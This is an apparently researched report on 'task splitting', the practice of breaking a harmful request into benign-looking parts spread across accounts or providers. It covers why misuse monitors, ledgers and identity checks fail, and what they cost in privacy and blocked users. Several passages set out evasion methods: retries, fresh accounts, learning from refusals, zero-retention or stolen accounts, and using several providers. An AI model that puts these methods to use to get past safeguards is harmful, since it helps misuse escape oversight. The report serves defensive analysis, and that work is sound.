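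The easy case is artificial because one recognisable account would have to send all of a part's benign requests, about 31 on average. A student who needs part A once for a course is closer to the hard case.

The researchers also tested 800 arrangements between these extremes, assigning the benign requests at random to varying numbers of accounts and allowing the defence to block 1% of the requests. Attack success was 80% in the median arrangement, 36% at the 5th percentile and 91% at the 95th. Having some returning users therefore helps the defence, but usually not enough to stop most attacks.

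### Why retries remove the advantage

Blocking the first request from a new account has an obvious weakness, because the attacker's second request from that account is no longer the first. More generally, if the service releases each part with probability r per attempt, and the attacker may make R independent attempts at each of n parts, then:

attack success = [1 − (1 − r)^R]ⁿ

If a task has three parts and each request is released half the time, an attacker who tries each part once gets all three 12.5% of the time (0.5³). With up to five attempts per part, the attacker gets any given part with probability 96.9% (1 − 1/32) and all three with probability 90.9%, using fewer than six requests on average.

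The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. To make retries useless, a provider would have to recognise and refuse A every time, even when it is reworded or comes from a new account. If attackers look like ordinary users, the provider would have to refuse A to everyone, which a partial defence was meant to avoid.

A second theorem covers retries when ordinary users also try again after a refusal. If β is the share of all matched benign requests that the service blocks, including repeats, the limit becomes:

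attack success ≥ 1 − β ÷ (d × [R − (R − 1)β])

Here d is the share that full protection would block if nobody retried. It is 0.80% for returning users and 17.54% for new ones. The table applies the formula with β = 1%.

| Attempts allowed per part | Lowest possible attack success, returning users | Lowest possible attack success, new users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 37.1% | 97.1% |
| 5 | 74.8% | 98.9% |
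| 16 | 92.1% | 99.6% |

The rise depends partly on how the provider counts refusals. Stopping someone who tries 16 times takes 16 refusals, and an equally persistent ordinary user also adds 16 to the total, which quickly uses up a limit of 1% of requests. If the provider instead counts each ordinary user who never gets an answer as one refusal, the formula no longer depends on the number of attempts. The theorem therefore shows only that refusing consistently uses up more of a limit on blocked requests, not that retries defeat a consistent refusal.

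Attackers can also learn from refusals. Sun and colleagues gave a standard learning algorithm only the service's decisions to allow or block its requests. Across 3,072 simulated settings, its median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach. The provider doesn't learn anything comparable, because it can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or a student.

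### Ten policies under two limits

The researchers began with 500 synthetic programming tasks, each with an unauthorised cyber objective, and used nine for development. Two DeepSeek models refused all the other 491 when asked directly. In 262 cases, the attacker's local model couldn't complete the task alone but succeeded after requesting the parts separately. The main collection is the 91 tasks that had at least ten matched benign requests for every part.

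They recreated the two worlds by keeping the log unchanged and varying only which of the matched requests belonged to the attacker, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising the style of the attacker's requests.

To count as usable, a policy could block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones, most of which came from real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers set each policy's threshold on one group of task families, then tested it on 20 others and on 11 more that had played no part in developing the defences. The table shows results with one attempt per part.

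| Policy | Attack success, main test | Matched benign requests blocked | Attack success, further families | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on words and letter patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, one request at a time | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Adapted *TwinGate* | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
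| Model that reads a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Model that reads descriptions of protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Model that reads neutral records of requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ledger that matches requests to known examples | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect global ledger | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

In the main test, the best policy that stayed within both limits stopped only 2.4% of attacks. On the further families, the same policy with the same threshold blocked almost two thirds of the matched benign requests. Badly placed thresholds were only part of the problem, because even when the researchers chose them with hindsight on those families, at least 96.3% of attacks succeeded with 1% of matched benign requests blocked, and at least 60.3% succeeded with 10% blocked.

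Some of this follows from the design, because the attacker's request could be any of the matched ones, so a rule that judges each text alone must block both kinds at about the same rate. The experiment is more informative about how well monitors recognise the parts. Five of the eight scoring methods distinguished requests for protected parts from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or more. Recognising a complete set was harder. A 35-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.76 on that task, and to catch every complete set it had to wrongly flag 48% of the incomplete ones.

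Two policies did well in an easier version of the test. With one attempt per part, average attack success was 8.75% against the word-pattern classifier and zero against the ledger of known examples. One retry raised both figures to about 99%. Presumably these policies had recognised the attacker's original wording, which the retry changed.

### How fair the retest was

The adapted monitors were considerably weaker than the originals. Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to judge excerpts from agents' conversations, and their monitor caught most attacks hidden in ordinary traffic. The adapted version used a model with 2 billion parameters, which received at most 400 characters of each request.

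Those 400 characters often contained nothing useful, because every matched benign request opened with the same 162-character passage, followed by a long description of the setting. In 2,488 of 2,491 test requests, the model's excerpt ended before the actual request began. When the researchers removed this material in a separate check, the clustering monitor gave 2,529 of 2,533 requests the same score. Because the monitor barely distinguished between requests, its results can't show how well a stronger version would work.

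Sun also led the work on *TwinGate*. The adaptation of *TwinGate* had a similar defect, as it read only the first 64 tokens, less than 5% of a typical request. With longer inputs, it distinguished protected parts from unrelated requests moderately well (AUC 0.78), but it still had no usable threshold because nearly every request closely matched something already in memory. The original 64-token version blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic at settings that met only the 1% limit on matched requests.

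The retest is therefore weak evidence against the original systems. The theorem is a better reason to expect them to fail when matched benign requests arrive from new accounts, because it also applies to stronger models that read the whole request.

### The price of a perfect ledger

The perfect global ledger records everything the service has released to anyone and blocks any request that would complete a set. It never misidentifies a part, so the only problem left is not knowing who holds which parts. If a student has received A and an engineer has received B, the service refuses C to everyone who asks after that.

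This stops every attack but blocks 22.3% of matched benign requests in the main test and 25.5% on the further families. The tasks in the main collection have four parts on average, so refusing one part of each would block about a quarter of the requests if all parts were requested equally often.

The ledger withholds whichever part comes last, which may not be the least popular one. Someone who knew all the requests in advance could have stopped every attack in the main test while blocking 17.1% of the matched benign requests. The ledger blocked 22.4% of the same set. A separate ledger for each account avoids blocking ordinary users, but it stops no attacks if the attacker requests each part from a new account.

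Whether the global ledger blocks too many benign requests depends on whether the provider measures them as a share of all benign requests or only of those that ask for a protected part. In one of the simulated traffic mixes, only 0.061% of benign requests asked for a protected part. Blocking about a quarter of those amounts to 0.0155% of all benign requests, or about one in 6,500. A provider might accept that for its most dangerous tasks. But the blocks would fall entirely on people who need those parts, and there would be more of them as the provider protected more tasks.

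### Does the result apply to real services?

The experiment covers only programming tasks, each with two to six outputs that the researchers could test separately. Laboratory work may not divide so neatly. It may also include a part that hardly anyone else wants, so that D is close to zero and the provider can refuse that part with little effect on other users.

In the tests on the further families, attack success depended heavily on the amount of benign demand. With one matched benign request for each attack request, the policy with the running summary held attack success to 39.8% on the first attempt while staying within both limits. Five attempts raised this to 84.2%. With about 11.6 benign requests for each attack request, every policy within the limits let at least 99.4% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. Public data doesn't show which condition is closer to a real service.

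It also does not show who combines answers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) proves a related limit for campaigns that copy a model through unlinkable accounts. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. The monitor can then detect the campaign with a probability of at most α/π. If α is 1% and π is 5%, the limit is 20%. If α is still 1% but such groups appear in 1% of weeks or fewer, the formula imposes no limit.

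Khilar also tested monitors on real ChatGPT conversations, treating each internet address as an account. In 86% to 100% of weeks, the monitors caught campaigns that used a mathematics dataset, with false alarms in about 2%. The best monitor caught only 4% of campaigns that reused real people's prompts and favoured mathematical ones. Attackers can therefore look like ordinary users if they have enough suitable requests to imitate, but they don't automatically do so.

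These tests favoured the monitors because the attacker controlled at least 14% of the accounts in each sample. At shares of 2.5% or less, no monitor was both sensitive and reliable. The campaigns were also large, with about 1,640 requests a week. Even slight differences from ordinary traffic add up over time, so a provider may eventually detect a long copying campaign, but a task split into three requests can be finished before enough evidence accumulates.

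The assumption that an attacker can keep opening new accounts without limit is less extreme than it sounds. On the further families, the attacker needed only about 3.5 new accounts per task against most policies, one for each request. Anthropic has reported a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks use false identities and stolen payment cards, according to Anthropic's 2026 misuse report.

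Separate accounts can still be linked. Anthropic traced copying campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and, in one case, shared payment methods, but its published cases can include only the accounts it managed to link. In the earlier timing study, Khilar found that random delays of up to 30 seconds didn't hide software that rotates through accounts. Giving each automated worker its own account did hide it, but could cut throughput by 39% to 45% where usage limits were tight, which wouldn't matter to someone with only three requests to send.

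The number of accounts matters more if the provider can be strict with new ones. Suppose it releases each part to a new account only 5% of the time, because most ordinary users have established accounts. An attacker who can make five attempts at each of three parts then gets all three 1.2% of the time. With fifty attempts at each part, this rises to 79%. Making new accounts expensive can protect the service even if the provider never learns which accounts belong to the same attacker.

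### Signals that the proof leaves out

The proof covers only requests, account labels and anything the provider can compute from them. Sun and colleagues name several kinds of evidence and control that fall outside it:

- reliable links between accounts, for instance through verified identities, payment details or reputation
- proof that a user has permission for a particular kind of work
- trustworthy information about who receives an answer and what happens afterwards
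- rate limits and other costs that restrict retries or new accounts
- restricted tools, sandboxes and controlled release, which limit how people can use or combine answers

When agents carry out the parts of a split task, the organisation whose systems they change may already have some of this information. An attacker who combines text answers on a private computer leaves no such record.

A provider can also try to create evidence. Khilar proposes slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this test took twelve weeks and exposed every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of innocent teams that switched to backup accounts.

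## Identity checks: making it harder to return as a new user

Sun and colleagues name reliable links between accounts as one of the missing signals. If each person could open only one account, a provider could keep one record per person and refuse part C to anyone who already had A and B. Most ordinary users want only one of the parts, so few would notice the restriction. US banks have applied a similar idea to cash for decades, and the results are public.

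### How banks add up split deposits

A US bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The report identifies the person who made the transaction and anyone that person was acting for. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office. Someone with $15,000 could avoid a report by splitting it into two smaller deposits, so in 1987 the Treasury required banks to add up each person's transactions over the day.

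The federal rule, eCFR's *Aggregation*, treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. The duty to report depends on what the institution knows. FinCEN considered a customer who sent cash through one agent of a money-transfer company, then took $7,000 to another agent on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. Under the rule, the company must report the total if it exceeds $10,000. A monitor that reads one AI conversation at a time is like one of the agents, while a record attached to the user lets the provider see that user's conversations together, as the company could see both transactions.

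In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers transactions "with one or more" institutions, so it also applies to someone who uses several banks, none of which could work out the total. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Banks must also file a suspicious activity report when transactions appear designed to avoid the reporting threshold.

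All of this depends on knowing who the customer is. Banks verify their customers' identities, and anyone without an account must show identification to buy $3,000 or more in bank cheques or money orders with cash.

The scheme has two advantages that an AI provider lacks. Cash has a common unit, so a bank can add $6,000 to $5,000 without knowing what the money is for. Parts A, B and C have no such unit, so the provider must know in advance which combinations are dangerous and recognise each part. A bank also normally accepts the cash and files a report, which has little effect on an innocent customer, whereas a provider that refuses part C denies the user the answer.

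Adding up transactions also means recording small ones before anyone knows whether they will matter. One large bank told GAO that it collects details of the person handling the cash for transactions of $500 or more, and that much of this information never ends up in a report. An AI provider would similarly have to record everyone's requests for A to recognise the few people who later ask for B and C.

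### What the reports produce

Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Filings of this kind started 11.7% of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal division opened. Within that 11.7%, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report, so cash reports started about 1% of all the division's investigations.

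Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues that the system doesn't work. Anthony mistakes the 9.2% for a share of all investigations, but correcting the error makes cash reports look even less productive. If the division opened about 2,631 investigations, as Anthony estimates from earlier years, about 28 began with cash reports, or one for every 760,000 cash reports filed. About 275 began with suspicious activity reports, or one for every 17,500 filed.

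Cash reports can also help with investigations already under way, so counting only the investigations they started understates their value. According to the IRS (2026), the main subject had at least one cash report in 66.8% of the investigations it opened, and in 89.1% of those, the subject had a report that combined several transactions. The adding-up rule therefore produced a record on the main subject in about 60% of investigations. But the IRS doesn't compare these subjects with similar people who weren't under investigation, and an honest restaurant owner may also have many cash reports.

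GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to look at about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023, although nearly all the agencies with direct access considered the reports important. These figures don't show how many people the rules deterred.

Suspicious activity reports were more than 40 times as likely as cash reports to start an investigation, as expected, because the bank has already noticed something odd. This suggests that knowing who users are will help an AI provider most when it has another reason to suspect them.

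### What they cost

Adjusted for inflation, the $10,000 threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO estimates that adjusting it would have cut the number of reports filed each year since 2014 by at least 90%. The threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026, when lawmakers pressed FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Banks can exempt some regular business customers, but large and regional banks told GAO they seldom do because filing is cheaper and legally safer. An AI company that faced penalties for missing misuse might also report too much.

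The law behind these rules is the Bank Secrecy Act. Anthony cites an estimate that puts the yearly cost of compliance for the financial industry at $59 billion. He also mentions people who lost their bank accounts because of the rules, but doesn't say how many.

The ban on splitting deposits has hurt people whose money was legal. In *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the tax agency had mainly pursued people and businesses with lawful incomes. Of 278 investigations in which auditors could determine the source of the money, 91% involved legal funds, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. In 231 cases the auditors also found no tax violation, yet the owners forfeited $17.3 million, the ABA Banking Journal reports.

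Some of these people may have split their deposits deliberately, which is illegal even when the money comes from a lawful source. But splitting deposits doesn't prove that someone has criminal income to hide, and most people in the audit had none. AI users also have innocent reasons to divide their work among accounts, such as keeping an employer's projects separate from their own. A provider that treated divided work as proof of misuse could make the same mistake as the tax agency.

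### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI requires verification for some of its products, models and features. A person photographs a government-issued ID and may also have to take a selfie. A business gives its legal name and address, and OpenAI may ask for a registration number and official documents. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation and may be blocked for trying to verify more.

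This is stricter than the rule OpenAI introduced in April 2025, which allowed each ID to be used to verify one organisation every 90 days (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). Under that rule, someone could use one passport to verify about four organisations a year.

Anthropic asks for identification when people use certain capabilities, during routine checks of its platform, and for other safety or legal reasons. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds each person's ID and selfie. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems.

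Neither company requires ID for all use. Someone who fails OpenAI's check keeps their existing access. The limit of one verification per person therefore protects the restricted features, but it doesn't stop an attacker from spreading harmless-looking requests across several unverified accounts.

Checks on organisations are limited by the records they rely on. The Iranian operator in Anthropic's 2026 report registered accounts to 16 single-person organisations. Asking each for an official registration number would have made this harder, but one person can register several companies. A public record of company owners could expose the connection. In the United States, however, a March 2025 rule change exempted about 99% of the entities that previously had to report their owners to FinCEN, according to GAO.

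### Trusted access for sensitive work

Providers also use identity checks to give some customers more help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* presented this as a way to support defensive security work without giving everyone the same capabilities. By April 2026 the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, at first giving only a handful of partners the model's most advanced cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported.

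The programme, now part of a product line called Daybreak, had these levels in late November 2026, according to OpenAI:

| Level | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Nothing; the usual safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
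| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red customers with separate approval | Access to that specialised model |

Customers may not resell this access, pass it to third parties or build it into products for their own customers. These terms address the problem that a reseller's account can contain many people's requests.

OpenAI says individuals also need a physical security key, which holds a login secret that nobody can copy. But they can keep using other passkeys, including ones stored on a phone or in a password manager, so the requirement protects better against account theft than against an account holder who wants to sell access.

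For biology, OpenAI vets organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and their connection to the institution, and to describe research that fits its mission. The institution must have ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its staff and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. These terms make the institution responsible for monitoring its staff, and it can see more of their work than just their prompts.

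Trusted access can ease the trade-off that Sun and colleagues proved for accounts that a provider can't link. Suppose benign users make ten requests for part A during an attack, eight of them from vetted researchers. The provider can answer those eight and refuse A to everyone else. Full protection then means refusing two benign requests instead of ten, provided the attacker can't pass the vetting or get A from someone who has.

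This works for parts that look sensitive, such as questions about virology. It does little for parts that look ordinary, because most people who ask for them would have no reason to apply for special access. To protect those parts in the same way, a provider would have to make nearly everyone verify their identity.

### Proving that an account is new without giving a name

An anonymous credential lets a person prove that they have passed an identity check without revealing who they are. One design, which gives each person a single pseudonym per service, works as follows:

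1. The person's device creates a secret number s and sends the issuer a sealed version of it, called a commitment. The issuer might be a government office or a bank.
2. The issuer checks the person's ID and confirms that this person doesn't already have a credential. It then signs the sealed number without learning s.
3. When the person joins a service, the device calculates a pseudonym from s and the service's name. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the issuer signed s and that the pseudonym comes from the same s, but reveals nothing else about s or the person.
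4. The service checks the proof and looks for the pseudonym in its records. If the pseudonym is already there, the person gets their old account back, along with any ban.

The pseudonym can be calculated as:

pseudonym = gˢ mod p

Here g is a number derived from the service's name, p is a large prime number, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Suppose p is 23, s is 3, and two services have g = 4 and g = 9. The person's pseudonym is 18 at the first service, because 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 18, and 16 at the second. The person has the same pseudonym each time they return to a service. With numbers this small, anyone could find s by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers large enough to make that impractical.

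Because the issuer never learns s, it can't work out which pseudonym belongs to which passport, even if it compares records with the service. Payment details, internet addresses or the conversations could still identify the person.

Another design allows a limited number of uses, say three a month. The device calculates a serial number from s, the current month and a counter, and proves that the counter is between 1 and 3. The service can't link the three uses, but a fourth in the same month would repeat a serial number. This would limit mass registration, but three unlinkable accounts are enough for an attacker to request A, B and C separately. One lasting pseudonym per service is better for detecting split tasks, because the provider can attach a ledger to it.

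If every user needed such a credential, a banned attacker could no longer return just by registering another email address. But an honest person who lost their device would lose access permanently unless the issuer signed a new secret, which would give them a new pseudonym and a clean record. Allowing one replacement a year would give every attacker one fresh start a year, unless the system could also carry over the old record.

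### Borrowed credentials and several providers

People can sell or lend their credentials, so identity checks are likely to hinder large copying campaigns, which need many accounts, much more than small split tasks. Moonshot's copying campaign against Claude used 5,380 accounts, so under a rule of one account per person it would have needed thousands of willing sellers. Someone who splits a task into three parts needs only two helpers or two stolen identities.

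An attacker can also get each part of a harmful task from a different company. If each person has a different pseudonym at each company, the companies can't combine their records, which protects ordinary users' privacy but also hides the attack. The companies could use the same pseudonym for each person, but they could then build a joint history of everything that person asked.

Banks can share information without merging all their records. More than 7,200 US financial institutions have registered to exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorism, according to FinCEN. About 65,000 suspicious activity reports, 1.4% of the total, mentioned such exchanges in the 2025 fiscal year. Law enforcement agencies can also ask institutions to search for particular suspects. That year, 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 matches, an average of about nine per subject.

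AI companies share some leads too, such as the tip from OpenAI that led Anthropic to an influence operation in Kenya. But this kind of sharing starts with a suspicion, and if three companies each receive one harmless-looking request, none has a reason to contact the others. Matching verified names across companies wouldn't be simple either, because Anthropic promises to share verification data only with the user and its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires disclosure.

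### Models that need no account

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home needs no account, so identity checks have no effect on that work. Checks on a commercial service can prevent at most the misuse uplift from that service, which may be small. In the biology test by Brown and colleagues, perfect identity checks at OpenAI would have removed only the 10 points that GPT-5 added to Qwen2.5-72B's score.

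Identity checks can be more useful when a commercial model is much more capable than any model an attacker could download. This supports OpenAI's decision to put its strictest requirements on its newest and most specialised cyber models. The benefit will shrink as open-weight models catch up, so a provider would need to review which capabilities still justify the checks.

### Should identification be compulsory?

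The best argument for requiring every user to identify themselves is that attackers can get around partial checks by splitting a task into requests that look ordinary and so need no verification. If everyone had one verified account, bans would last longer and a ledger for each person would become useful. Investigators could also find an attacker after the harm came to light, which might deter people who fear being caught.

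But verifying someone's name doesn't reveal what they intend. According to Brown and colleagues, the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about several separate matters instead of asking directly how to build a bomb. Confirming his identity would not have shown how those questions were connected, and the threat of being traced does little to deter an attacker who doesn't expect to escape.

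Compulsory identification would also reveal far more about ordinary users than a bank's cash report, which contains names and amounts, because an AI account may contain questions about a person's health, politics or legal problems. According to TechRadar, some Claude users were already worried in April 2026 about what would happen to their ID data. People who feared exposure might stop asking about sensitive subjects even if no one ever read their questions.

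Others would lose access because they couldn't pass the check. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject expired and digital IDs, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Mistakes are hard to challenge at OpenAI because staff can't override a failed verification or explain the details. After a technical fault in its process, the company removed some people's Daybreak Blue access and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. They could still use ChatGPT, but if verification were compulsory for everything, a similar fault could cut them off completely.

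The banking figures are also evidence against requiring identity checks for every user, since reports on everyone who passed a threshold led to far fewer investigations than reports based on suspicion. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an AI provider would use identity mainly to connect requests and enforce bans, which the figures don't measure. But even with checks, attackers could borrow identities, split their requests among several companies or run a model at home. The case for compulsory checks is therefore much stronger for the most dangerous capabilities than for ordinary use.

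Anonymous credentials would remove much of the privacy objection to wider checks, but they would leave investigators with no name to follow up. The credentials also would not help people without acceptable documents, because the issuer still has to check who each person is.

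## What history-aware defences must store, and the cost to privacy

Recognising a returning user, whether by passport or by anonymous credential, helps against split tasks only if the provider has kept some information from that user's earlier requests. The provider has to store this information before it knows which requests will matter.

The requests a defence must store can be very ordinary. Brown and colleagues cite a threat report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step, for instance to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Finding them meant comparing many sequences of requests. Any record detailed enough to show the fraud would also contain honest applicants' cover letters, with their names and past employers.

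### What a defence can keep

| What the provider keeps | What it can detect | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Any pattern a monitor can recognise, including ones nobody knew about when the user wrote | Everything the user asked and received |
| Each user's most suspicious requests | Split tasks whose parts look at least slightly unusual | The user's worst-looking requests, out of context |
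| Summaries | Combinations of parts, if the summary mentions each one | The subjects the user raised, along with any errors in the summary |
| Risk scores | Repeated suspicious behaviour, but not parts that each look harmless | That the provider suspected someone, without the evidence |
| Embeddings | Requests with similar subjects or aims | Usually the subject, and sometimes the text |
| A ledger of protected parts | Combinations that the provider has listed in advance | That the user received something on a list of dangerous parts |

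Only the full text lets a provider search past requests for a danger it has just learned about, because every other record contains only what seemed worth keeping when the request arrived.

The per-user buffer that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2025 holds at most 30 prompts, but for someone who has sent no more than that, it is a complete record of what they asked. The buffer also has no time limit, so a prompt stays until 30 others look more suspicious, which might never happen for a light user. Adding a time limit would solve this, but an attacker could then wait for an early part of a split task to expire before sending the rest.

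Brown and colleagues' 2026 cross-account monitor uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, to discard exact duplicates. A provider could keep only the hashes of known jailbreaks and still notice when another account sent one of them word for word. But changing a single character changes the hash, and the parts of a split task have different texts anyway.

### Recovering text from embeddings

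An embedding looks anonymous because it is only a list of numbers, and it isn't necessarily smaller than the text it represents. *TwinGate* reports a capacity of about 6 million requests in 40 gigabytes, which is up to 6.7 kilobytes per vector, while the text of a 100-word request takes about 0.6 kilobytes.

Someone who stole the vectors and had the same embedding model could test guesses by embedding a sentence such as "how do I appeal a deportation order" and looking for a stored vector that nearly matched. One of *TwinGate*'s two encoders is an existing model, so a thief might easily get a copy of it.

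Someone with a stored vector can also recover its text without starting from a guess. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to propose a text, embed it, compare the result with the target vector and correct the text repeatedly. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Longer texts are harder to recover word for word, so single requests are probably easier to recover from their vectors than long agent conversations.

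*TwinGate* keeps no account names, so a thief might learn that somebody had asked about a deportation order but not who, unless the request itself contained a name. Adding random noise to the vectors would make requests harder to recover, but it would also make the similarities that the monitor relies on harder to detect. Brown and colleagues do not report testing how well detection would work with the noise added.

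### How long Anthropic and OpenAI keep conversations

Both companies usually keep business customers' data for 30 days, and keep flagged material longer. The table shows the main terms in late 2026. Anthropic's terms for consumers, whether or not they allow training, date from 2025.

| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumers | 30 days, or up to 5 years if the user allows training | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 |
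| Anthropic, businesses using its most capable models | At least 30 days by default | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 |
| OpenAI's API, default | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | Nothing on eligible features | Images that may show child sexual abuse |

Keeping a classifier's score for seven years and the text for two creates a problem for people flagged by mistake. In the third year, Anthropic may still have the score but not the conversation that could show it was wrong.

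Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing a request. Customers need approval for it. OpenAI says it doesn't cover uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs or conversations stored on its servers, so these can remain until the customer deletes them.

OpenAI can also end zero retention for particular customers on particular models by giving them written notice. Under Private Retention, it keeps encrypted logs that its staff don't read unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it. The customers with the most suspicious traffic may therefore have the least privacy, which is desirable if the suspicion is right.

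Anthropic has a stricter rule for what it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from June 2026, and adds Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Businesses that use these models must by default accept at least 30 days' data retention. Older models stay under each customer's existing terms.

Anthropic stores conversations with its Covered Models because of task splitting and related attacks. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a jailbreak that sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and says that espionage and extortion campaigns only become visible across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, an automated system has flagged it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

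### What a monitor loses under zero retention

Suppose a user at a zero-retention customer asks for A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday, each in a new conversation. Refusals and real-time classifiers work as usual on each request, but by Wednesday the provider has no record of A or B. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually.

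If the user asks for all three in one conversation, the lack of a stored history matters less. The customer's software normally resends the earlier messages with each new one so that the model can follow the conversation, and a monitor that reads whole conversations can read them too.

Zero-retention accounts also weaken defences that track other accounts. If an attacker gets just one part through a zero-retention customer, a ledger covering all other accounts will never contain the complete set. If a tenth of accounts had zero retention and an attacker chose three accounts at random, all three would be visible 73% of the time (0.9³). An attacker who knew which accounts had zero retention could reduce that chance to zero by including one of them.

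Attackers can't simply sign up for such an account, because the providers approve these customers. But they can steal access to one, as the hacker in Anthropic's 2026 report did with other customers' keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. An attacker may also be an employee, or a user of a product the customer has built on the model. Some of those products can now offer zero retention to their own business customers.

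Neither company has said how much of its traffic comes from zero-retention customers, or how many attacks it misses there.

### Moving the record to the customer

Anthropic's 30-day rule met strong resistance. Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

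Both companies then proposed to leave the record with the customer. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards about two weeks later. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by 23 November, Anthropic's business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic also temporarily offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models. Willing's headline is overstated because 30 days' retention was still the default in late November.

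When OpenAI's software finds a problem, OpenAI receives only its category and severity, and the customer can look up the details in its own records. Anthropic's system sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says OpenAI wants to hold the alert and have the customer hold the case. He also points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. Under this arrangement, the customer has to investigate and protect the sensitive records it stores.

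This works well for a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to find the thief and knows what its staff were working on. But it also protects a dishonest customer, because the evidence goes to the people it incriminates. In that case the provider depends on its real-time classifiers and the information in the alert.

OpenAI's system may also store too little to catch a split task. Convective, a consultancy that read the technical guide, reports in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* that the system stores an interaction only if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. The system then encrypts the record and writes it to the customer's storage for 30 days. Parts A, B and C each look ordinary, so whether the system stores them would depend mostly on the sampling rule.

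If the rule sampled 10% of interactions independently, it would keep all three parts in 0.1% of attacks and at least two parts in 2.8%. Sampling 10% of accounts and keeping all their interactions would store about as much text but preserve all three parts in 10% of single-account attacks. Convective doesn't describe how OpenAI's rule works. Anthropic describes analysing a rolling window of traffic, which would avoid this problem if the window contains every interaction.

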